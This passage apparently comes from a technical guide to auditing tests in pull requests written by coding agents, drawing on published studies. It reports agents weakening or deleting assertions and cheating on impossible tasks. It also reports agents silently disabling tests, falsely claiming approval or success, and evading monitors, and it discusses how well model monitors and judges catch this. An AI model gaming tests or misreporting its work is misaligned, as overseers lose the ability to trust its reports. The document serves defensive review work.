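If the request is vague, a separate test writer has to guess what it means, and its tests may then reject correct code. For this reason, *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports false alarms as well as caught bugs, and it concludes that a person is still needed to write a correct specification. A separate test writer can also misread a clear request in the same way as the code's author, particularly if both use the same model.

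When a request is precise enough to write tests from, the best choice for most teams is probably one reviewer plus a separate test writer. The author agent writes its usual tests, the test writer adds a few based only on the request, and the reviewer reads both sets. If the two sets require different results for the same input, the team can ask whoever made the request which result is correct. Without a precise request, one reviewer with a short list of questions about tests is a better use of money than a second agent that has to guess.

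### Which test changes most need a reader?

The reviewer should first read changes to existing tests in a pull request that also changes the code they check. Suppose the web shop already had tests that expected a fee of 5 euros for orders of 120 and 80 euros. Under the new rule, the author agent is right to change the first expectation to 0. If it also changes the second to 0, it hides a bug. The test suite passes after both edits, and both change a 5 to a 0, so the reviewer can tell them apart only by comparing them with the request.

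Reading edits to existing tests closely needn't take long, because agents make relatively few of them. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests modified and deleted tests less often than human ones of the same size, and added tests more often. Of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests, 0.79% lost their oracle (the check that decides whether a test passes) altogether, compared with 0.49% in human ones. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless because the assertion was moved into a helper. A script can find the affected tests, and a reviewer can then decide whether each one still checks anything.

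The reviewer should check new tests just as carefully when the request sets a limit, a price or a permission. It should compare each expected value with the request, not with the code, and check that no mock has replaced the function under test.

Stale tests are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the diff. Shang and colleagues wrote a simple program that listed every test that called the changed code directly. The list included 59% of the stale tests, while the agents found 42% on average, but fewer than 2% of the listed tests were stale. A reviewer could start from such a list and look for tests whose assertions would hold under both the old and new behaviour.

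The reviewer should look for missing tests last, and should report one only when it can name a specific failure the test would catch. Vague comments such as "Add tests for error handling" give test review a bad reputation. A better comment is "No test covers a payment provider that times out after charging the card, and the retry on this line would charge it again", because the author learns of a possible defect and knows exactly what to test.

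## How is a test suite audited?

A test audit checks whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong, and whether they test for the right behaviour. Scripts and ordinary testing tools can do most of the first check, but the second needs a model or a person to read the specification.

| Step | What tools can do | What needs a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate new, changed and deleted tests | All of it | Nothing |
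| 2. Ask for a reason for every loosened or removed assertion | List the assertions | Judge whether the specification supports the reason |
| 3. Find tests that cannot fail | Flag missing assertions, and run the tests on deliberately broken code | Work out why a suspicious test still passes |
| 4. Run a bug fix's new tests on the old code | Run them | Check that they fail because of the bug |
| 5. Apply mutation testing | Make the faults and run the tests | Decide what the surviving faults mean |
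| 6. Trace each expected value to the specification | Very little, unless the specification is executable | Nearly all of it |
| 7. Keep some tests hidden from the author | Restrict access and run the tests | Write the tests |

The team has to arrange the last step before the author agent starts work.

A small billing function can illustrate the steps. Its specification is "A late fee of 5 euros is due from day 30", and the author agent has written this:

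```python
def late_fee(day):
    if day > 30:
        return 5
    return 0

def test_late_fee():
    assert late_fee(10) == 0
    assert late_fee(45) == 5
```

A customer who pays on day 30 owes the fee, but the code charges it only after day 30. Both assertions pass, and together they run every line, so line coverage is 100%.

### Changed and deleted tests

A script can sort tests into added, edited and deleted by comparing the suite before and after the change. A poor new test usually doesn't reduce the project's protection, but an edit or deletion can remove protection that someone relied on. A test moved to another file looks like a deletion and an addition, so the script should match tests by content before anyone reviews them.

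The script then lists every assertion that the change removed or loosened. A loosened assertion accepts more results than before. For example, changing `late_fee(45) == 5` to `late_fee(45) >= 0` lets a fee of 0 or 500 euros pass when the correct fee is 5. The author of the change has to justify each of these edits from the specification. The old test's failure isn't enough justification, because the test may have caught a bug.

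*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on training a small coding agent, gives a useful rule for such cases. If a correct solution would make the new assertion true, the agent has only adapted the test to the new behaviour. If the test now accepts something a correct solution would never do, the agent has weakened it. The researchers had a reference solution for each task, but a pull request has none, so the reviewer must work out from the request what a correct solution would do.

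Running the old tests on the new code is another easy check. If they still pass, the test edits aren't hiding a failure that the old tests would have caught, although the edited tests may catch fewer mistakes later.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, used a screen of this kind on four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They worked on up to 20 small projects, with three steps in each, and edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps. The screen looked for three things:

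- assertions that the agent had removed from existing test files
- new markers that tell the test runner to skip a test
- code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the project's original ones

The screen flagged 45 steps, always because assertions had been removed (101 lines in total). No agent added a skip marker, and the screen never detected the third problem.

These results are reassuring about current agents on easy work. Without extra rules to follow, the agents passed about 98% of the hidden tests, so they must rarely have faced a failing test they couldn't satisfy honestly. Dhuri doesn't report why the agents removed the 101 lines, and some removals may have been ordinary rewriting.

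### Tests that cannot fail

Many linters flag tests that have no assertion or that compare something with itself, such as `late_fee(45) == late_fee(45)`. Kim and colleagues describe a case that is harder to spot. An agent wrote a test for the Python library scikit-learn that required every threshold to be at most 1 or at least 0. Every number meets at least one of those conditions, so the test would pass whatever the code did. The agent should have written "and" instead of "or".

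A team can find many of these tests without a model by breaking the function on purpose. If the team makes `late_fee` return −999 for every input, any test meant to check the fee should fail. A test that still passes may have an empty assertion, or a mock may have replaced the function. The test may also legitimately check something else, so someone should read it before deleting it.

When a pull request fixes a bug, at least one of its new tests should fail on the old code. Suppose a customer reports the day-30 error, and the author agent changes `>` to `>=` and adds `assert late_fee(31) == 5`. That assertion passes on both versions, so it is no evidence that the agent fixed the bug. A test for day 30, such as `assert late_fee(30) == 5`, would fail on the old code and pass on the new.

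The reason a new test fails on the old code also matters, because a test that imports a helper function introduced by the fix will crash there whether or not it checks the bug. A refactoring shouldn't change behaviour, so new tests for it should pass on the old code as well, as long as the functions they call already existed.

Running the tests is safer than relying on a model's account of what they do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for real software issues so that no correct solution could pass. They then ran the altered tests on the unfixed code and on the known fix, both of which should have failed. At least one version passed 8.8% of the altered tests for one kind of alteration and 3.4% for another, and the researchers discarded those tests.

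### Mutation testing on the late fee

A mutant is a copy of the code with one of the mutation tool's deliberate faults. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and otherwise the mutant survives. Four mutants of the late-fee function give these results:

| Mutant | Fee on day 10 (test expects 0) | Fee on day 45 (test expects 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 5 | Survives |
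| `>` becomes `<` | 5 | 0 | Killed |
| 30 becomes 31 | 0 | 5 | Survives |
| 5 becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | Killed |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out those that no test could kill:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here it is 2/4, or 50%, even though coverage is 100%.

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original code on every input. If days are always whole numbers, changing `day > 30` to `day >= 31` produces one. Counting it as a fifth mutant would lower the score to 2/5, or 40%, although the tests would be no worse. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a tool that divides the killed mutants by all mutants may report too low a score. A model can suggest which survivors are equivalent. But if it wrongly labels one as equivalent, a real gap in the tests disappears from the list of survivors, so the model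 should have to explain why both versions behave the same on every input.

The survivors are more useful than the score. The first one differs from the code only on day 30 and the other only on day 31, so the tests are missing the boundary. Suppose that the author agent fills the gap by running its own code and copying the results:

```python
assert late_fee(30) == 0
assert late_fee(31) == 5
```

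These assertions kill both surviving mutants and raise the mutation score to 100%, but now a test passes only if the code keeps the mistake, as could happen with the shipping function. Only the specification shows that the fee on day 30 should be 5.

Even when the code is correct, a perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the faults the tool tried. Once the function uses `>=`, tests at days 10, 30 and 45 kill all four corresponding mutants. None of those tests would fail if the function's threshold changed from 30 to 29, which would charge customers a day early. A team therefore gains little from a fixed target such as 80%, which also encourages an author agent to write tests for trivial mutants. It makes more sense to mutate only the lines that a pull request changes, which saves computing time, and have the reviewer read the surviving mutants.

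### Artificial faults and real bugs

A swapped operator is a simple fault, but many real bugs come from a forgotten case or a misunderstood rule. Engineers at Meta have used language models to write more realistic mutants aimed at a particular concern, such as privacy, and then write tests that kill them. The new tests have to pass on the existing code, so they mainly protect it against future mistakes. If the code is already wrong, such a test can preserve the error, as the day 30 test did.

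Another option is to run the suite on programs known to be wrong. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect submissions for each. They measured how often a suite caught a wrong program (the detection rate) and the share of problems for which it caught every wrong program (which they call verifier accuracy).

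When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, many of the tests were invalid. The remaining tests often had a detection rate below 60%, and they caught every wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' solutions easily passed the models' own tests but did much worse on official ones.

Ma and colleagues also found that suites built mainly from model-generated material missed bugs written by people far more often than bugs written by models. They explain that models' errors cluster around a few patterns, while people make a wider range of mistakes. The tests missed many model-written bugs too, so the problem also matters to teams whose code all comes from agents. The researchers submitted model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, to the contest site LeetCode. Of these, 20% of the solutions to medium problems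 and 40% of those to hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a given bug, and let ρ be the correlation between tests, which is high if they tend to catch the same bugs. By the approximation that Ma and colleagues use, n tests are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that p is 10% and ρ is 0.05. Fifty independent tests would catch the bug 99.5% of the time. With the correlation, 50 tests are worth about 14.5 independent ones and catch it about 78% of the time, and no number of further tests would raise that above about 88%. The detection rates in the experiments levelled off in much the same way.

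To fix this, the researchers showed a model correct human solutions, along with failed attempts and their corrections, and had it write test inputs aimed at those mistakes. A known correct program supplied the expected outputs. They compared this with random inputs on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests for each. The detection rate rose from 81.1% to 90.6%. The share of problems on which the suite caught every wrong program rose from 16.7% to 32.6%, so the better suites still missed at least one wrong program on about two thirds of the problems.

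The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably write better tests. Unlike a contest problem, a billing system has no official solution or set of failed submissions, but it does have a history of fixed bugs. A team can put an old bug back into a copy of the code and see whether the suite catches it, which amounts to mutation testing with a real bug. The team should leave out the test written for the original fix, because it would catch the bug too easily.

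### Tracing expected values to the specification

For each expected value, the reviewer should find the sentence in the specification that determines it. "Due from day 30" determines the fee on days 30 and 45, and implies that there is none on day 10. If no sentence determines a value, the reviewer should ask whoever wrote the specification. For example, the late-fee specification doesn't define day 1, which could be the day of the invoice or the day after.

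Taking the values from the code under test instead creates what *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls a "circularity of error".

One way to avoid the circle is to hide the tests' expected values from the model, so that it can't simply agree with them. A script gives the model only the specification and the inputs (days 10, 30 and 45), the model works out the fees, and the script compares its answers with the expected values. A person then checks any mismatch against the relevant sentence of the specification.

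*Consistency Meets Verification* uses a more elaborate method that also needs no known correct solution. It cross-checks generated tests against several candidate programs and relies on agreement between them. Agreement can filter out an error in one attempt, but it helps little if most attempts share the same misreading of the specification.

Expected values can also be too strict. When OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, it found tests that rejected correct solutions, some because they required details that weren't in the issue. A late-fee test would have this fault if it required a particular error message for a negative day that isn't in the specification. The reviewer should flag such a test even though it passes, because it will reject a correct change later.

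### Keeping some tests hidden

A few hidden tests make it harder for an author agent to write code that passes only the tests it can see. They should cover behaviour that the specification states clearly and run somewhere the author agent cannot access.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests cut cheating on their impossible tasks to nearly zero. But it also lowered the agents' scores on the normal versions of the tasks, probably because an honest agent can learn a good deal from the tests about what the code should do. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores. It stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code to fit them. A sensible compromise is therefore to give the author agent read-only access to most of the tests and hide the rest.

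*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on LiveCodeBench problems. A language-model judge did very well in clear cases, while hidden tests improved detection only minimally. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Zhong and colleagues, who hid the tests to prevent cheating, whereas *EvilGenie* used extra tests to detect it afterwards.

The judge's success may not carry over to larger projects either. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that monitored the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on real software issues, where changes can involve many files. Some agents cited "backward compatibility" as the reason for following a wrong test, and the monitor did not flag this as cheating. The monitors were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and current models may catch more.

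Hidden tests also catch honest misunderstandings. In Dhuri's study, some agents worked with a file of general coding rules, one of which required certain operations to check an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request. Codex CLI applied this rule to operations that the task hadn't mentioned, and its average score on the hidden tests was 67.7%, compared with 99.0% without the file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

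Dhuri concedes that the agent's reading of the rules was defensible, since the file also had an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. The hidden tests reflected his reading and never sent a key. A failed hidden test therefore shows that two readings of the task differ, and someone still has to decide which is right.

Hidden tests become less useful as the author agent learns about them. If the agent receives the exact input and expected output after each failure, it can eventually fit its code to the whole set. The team can instead report the rule the code broke, such as "the fee is wrong at the start of the late period", and replace any test it has to reveal.

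### How often do agents game tests?

*ImpossibleBench* remains the most direct measurement of how often agents cheat on tests, although its models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhong and colleagues made each task impossible by either changing one expected value to contradict the task or adding an assertion that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking those instructions or writing code that violated the task, so they used the pass rate as the cheating rate.

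GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the real software issues whose tests had one wrong value and on 54% of those whose tests had contradictory assertions. It cheated on only 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests had one wrong value. Agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy issues than on impossible versions of hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

These rates overstate how often agents would damage a real project. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a false assertion in a test back to a true one. This counted as cheating because the agent had been told not to change the tests, but the edit improved the test. An auditor would want to know about the edit but might well accept it.

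The instructions made a large difference, and so did an option to stop and hand the task to a person. All the figures below are for tasks with contradictory assertions:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, real software issues | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, real software issues | 55% | 50% |
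| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5, real software issues | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | o3, real software issues | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. But when agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, average cheating on the contradictory software issues rose from 33% to 38%, while the success rate on normal tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

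Newer measurements cover cheating in general rather than test tampering specifically. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

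The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, reports higher cheating rates on its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a low of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model, and 78% for Grok. The same model can have very different rates on different tests, and neither figure predicts how often it will cheat on a team's own work.

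Gray Swan argues in its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%" because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent would cheat about four times in 100 such opportunities. Many tasks offer no tempting shortcut, so this doesn't mean that four in every 100 pull requests would be bad.

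*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to ordinary use, as it examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and of evading a monitor in around 2%, though the two groups may overlap. In some of these sessions, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them anyway without saying so. In others, an agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work. Both figures cover many kinds of behaviour, so if they include disabled tests, the rate for those alone must be lower.

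### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

Kim and colleagues drew up 17 categories for checking their agent's work. Several concern agents that look up the official solution or the hidden tests, which is mainly a problem for benchmarks. The following apply to ordinary pull requests too:

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| The change removes or loosens an assertion | The request changed the behaviour, and the new assertion matches it |
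| An existing test now has a marker that skips it or expects it to fail | The marker is in a temporary test that the agent wrote for its own use |
| The pull request should fix the code but changes only tests | One of the "test" files contains code that the program uses |
| The change alters which tests run, or how assertions work | The setting affects only how results are displayed |
| New code handles the reported example and little else | The bug really occurs only in that case, for example on one platform |
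| A broad error handler hides the reported failure | The handler is narrow and deals with the cause |
| A new test cannot fail | The agent made an honest slip |
| The agent reports passing tests, but its log shows no passing run | The log is incomplete |

The researchers treat the last two signs as problems with the agent's reporting, and don't count them as cheating on their own.

Simple rules first flagged 546 of 2,499 runs as suspicious, and language-model judges then examined the flagged runs with the reference solution at hand. Only 31 of the flags (5.7%) held up. The rules had flagged normal work such as looking through a project's history and updating tests for a new feature. About five of the 31 were close calls in which the agent may have misunderstood the task. The rules are therefore useful for choosing which runs to read, but a team that blocked every flagged change would stop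 about 17 legitimate ones for each real case.

The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of the runs, but the paper also gives attempt rates of 2.5% and 3.07% and does not explain why they differ. It states that no attempt succeeded, yet an appendix labels one case as effective. The judges read only the runs that the rules flagged, so these figures exclude any cheating the rules missed.

Most of the confirmed attempts weakened a test that the benchmark used for grading. They had no effect because the benchmark replaced the edited test files with its own copies before grading. Ordinary repositories don't do this, so a weakened test stays weakened after the merge. A team can get some of the same protection by running the main branch's tests on every pull request and having a person approve any failures caused by changed requirements.

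## Does a model reviewer share the author's blind spots?

An error gets past review only if the author makes it and the reviewer then misses it:

escape rate = author's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on that author's errors

Suppose an author agent gets 20% of its changes wrong, and the reviewer misses 30% of errors in general. At that rate, 6% of all changes contain an error that escapes review. But if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author, it may miss 60% of this author's errors, which raises the figure to 12%. A team can't detect this from a benchmark score, because benchmarks measure recall on bugs from other projects, not on the errors of the team's own author agent.

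The same problem limits the value of a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, 9% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, 19.5% when the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 30% when the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches 35% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 70% when their misses are independent.

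Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose two reviewers never miss the easier half of the errors, and each independently has a 60% chance of missing any error in the harder half. Each then misses 30% of all errors, and 18% are missed by both, which is a correlation of about 0.43. In Yang and colleagues' study, 18% of the bugs were missed by both Claude Opus 5 and the human reviewers, compared with the 14% expected if their misses were independent. Some overlap is therefore normal, and the question is how much it increases when a model reviews code that it, or a similar model, wrote.

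### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

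*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

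Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at about 127 if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle at one of the points can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. Attending the same university didn't explain the overlap either, since each of the common faults they had analysed occurred at both universities.

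Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and might not hold for others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

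In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 made no mistakes on the million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more of the other 21 failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

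Using a different tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool (34 of 52) and 55% of pairs from different tools (87 of 158).

The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for instance when the points are almost in a line.

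Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily corrects a mistake that only one program makes. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each, because programs with the shared mistake outvoted any that were right.

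### Do models give the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

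Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a well-designed question has a tempting wrong answer. Having the same developer increased agreement slightly, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other after adjustment for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the reviewer's miss rate. Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and objects if its answer differs from the author's. It misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the author got wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the author's, it misses 30% of the author's errors (50% × 60%).

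Overall agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are usually right will agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for this with the following measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose that two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. (The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

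The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. They also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

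Neither of these two studies used code, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) tested ten small open models on 525 bugs from real Java projects, with each model proposing ten fixes per bug. For 205 of the bugs, at least one of the 100 proposed fixes passed the project's tests.

Testing 100 candidate fixes for every bug takes many test runs, so the researchers compared ways of choosing ten. The ten that most resembled the other candidates included a working fix for only 22 to 25 bugs. Taking one candidate from each model produced a working fix for 97 bugs, and choosing a varied set raised that to as many as 167. The researchers call choosing similar candidates a "popularity trap" because the most common kind of answer is often wrong.

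The result is limited evidence against voting, because the researchers compared the text of the fixes and did not count votes on what the code should do. A varied set of fixes also has an advantage even if models don't share errors, since ten near-copies amount to little more than one attempt. But the study is a good reason not to treat agreement between several models as proof that their code is right.

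These studies show that models' errors overlap, but they don't explain why. A reviewer may have the same gaps in knowledge as the author, reason in the same way, or rate its own work too highly, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Missing knowledge

Zietsman tested what reviewers miss without a specification. Each of his three experiments used five short Python functions with one planted bug each, and every reviewer examined each function five times. He also wrote an executable specification for each function, and these caught every bug.

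The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule and a loop that ends at the wrong point. Claude caught all of them in every run. Zietsman had expected it to miss some, and he narrowed his hypothesis to bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular field.

The second experiment used bugs of that kind. Claude always caught an insurance premium that assumed a 365-day year, a flat tax that should have used brackets, and a maintenance rule that waited for two limits to be reached when either should have been enough. It caught an error in a start-up's share calculation in four of five runs. It missed the last bug in all five runs. In that bug, the code interpolated between two interest rates in a straight line instead of using the bond market's log-linear convention. Each time, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted but declared the code correct.

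Zietsman ran this experiment twice because the functions' descriptions in the first version stated the conventions, so Claude could simply compare the code with the description. The results above come from the second version, which used neutral descriptions.

For the third experiment, he added reviewers from other companies:

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
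| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Injury's external cause accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong weights in the check digit of a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

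All four reviewers missed the medical coding rule in every run. Claude missed the fuel reserves bug and, worse, stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule.

Zietsman calls these results directional. The samples are tiny, and he planted the bugs instead of collecting real ones. The specifications had an unfair advantage because he aimed them at bugs he already knew about. Two of the four reviewers also ran on Anthropic models.

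The bugs were planted, not made by an author agent, so the experiments show what reviewers overlook but don't show that authors overlook the same things. Zietsman also concludes that the medical rule was missing from every model's training data, but he doesn't report asking the models about it directly. They may have been able to state the rule but failed to apply it.

Newer models may well have learned more of these published conventions, but public training data won't include a rule that exists only inside one company. Zietsman notes that a public experiment can't test this case, though it is probably the most important one for a business. The remedy is to give the reviewer the rule, as Anthropic did in its experiment with Claude Mythos 5.

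### Shared habits of reasoning

The specification gave the agents that wrote the missile program all the information they needed, including the condition about the circle. They still took the same wrong shortcut, even with different tools and programming languages. A reviewer that takes the same shortcut will conclude that the code is correct.

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong solutions to programming contest problems by which tests each one passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical results, while human solutions varied more. Ma and colleagues found a related weakness in model-written tests, which catch models' typical mistakes more often than people's.

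The similarity score overstates how many failures the solutions share, because it also counts the tests that both pass. With 20 tests, two solutions that each fail a different one have a similarity of 0.8 but no failures in common. The comparison by Ron and colleagues is more convincing because it measures whether programs fail on the same inputs.

A prompt should correct a reviewer's habits more easily than gaps in its knowledge. For example, a reviewer told to try three points that are almost in a line could work out that the circle through them is far too large. Working through examples like this would not reveal an unpublished company rule.

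### Preference for a model's own output

A model may also score its own work too highly. This is hard to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the scores with an independent judgement of quality. For code, test results can provide that judgement.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 177 programming problems. Each model then judged whether its own and the other models' solutions would pass each test. The researchers divided the rate at which a model marked failed tests as passed for its own code by its rate for code from unrelated models. In this section's opening example, the miss rates of 60% and 30% give a ratio of 2.

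| Judge | Ratio of misses, own code to unrelated models' code | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.2 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge. A high ratio can be tolerable when the miss rate it multiplies is small. For example, if GPT-5 missed 1% of other models' failures, it would miss about 20% of its own.

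Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared solutions of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had failures to judge. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty seems to explain much of its result there.

Even so, the remaining effect may not be a preference. If GPT-5 makes a reasoning error while writing the code and repeats it while judging, it will accept its own wrong code without favouring itself. A team that wants to predict how many errors will get past review can ignore the distinction, because the ratio includes both effects.

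Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to isolating favouritism by keeping the code the same and changing only where it appeared. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared as if a user had supplied it.

The researchers measured how well the model's ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, since the model and the patch were the same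 in each case.

Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar result for medical answers, where hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the author agent's name from a pull request is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much.

### Checking can be easier than writing

There is a good argument that a model can catch its own errors. A reviewer needs to find only one case that fails, whereas an author has to handle every case correctly. The author of the shipping function had to understand the request, find the right file and write the code and a test, while the reviewer can focus on one question, such as what happens to an order of exactly 100 euros. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing it.

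The score of 0.99 is the best evidence for this view. If models were generally blind to their own errors, their ratings of their own patches would have been close to chance. The test may have been fairly easy, though, because the models wrote each patch in a single attempt, and some of the failures may have been obvious on a second look.

*Coding Triangle* reports that one model, DeepSeek-V3, became more accurate at judging its own solutions on the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence because most of its solutions to those problems were wrong, so a judge that marked every solution wrong would also have done well.

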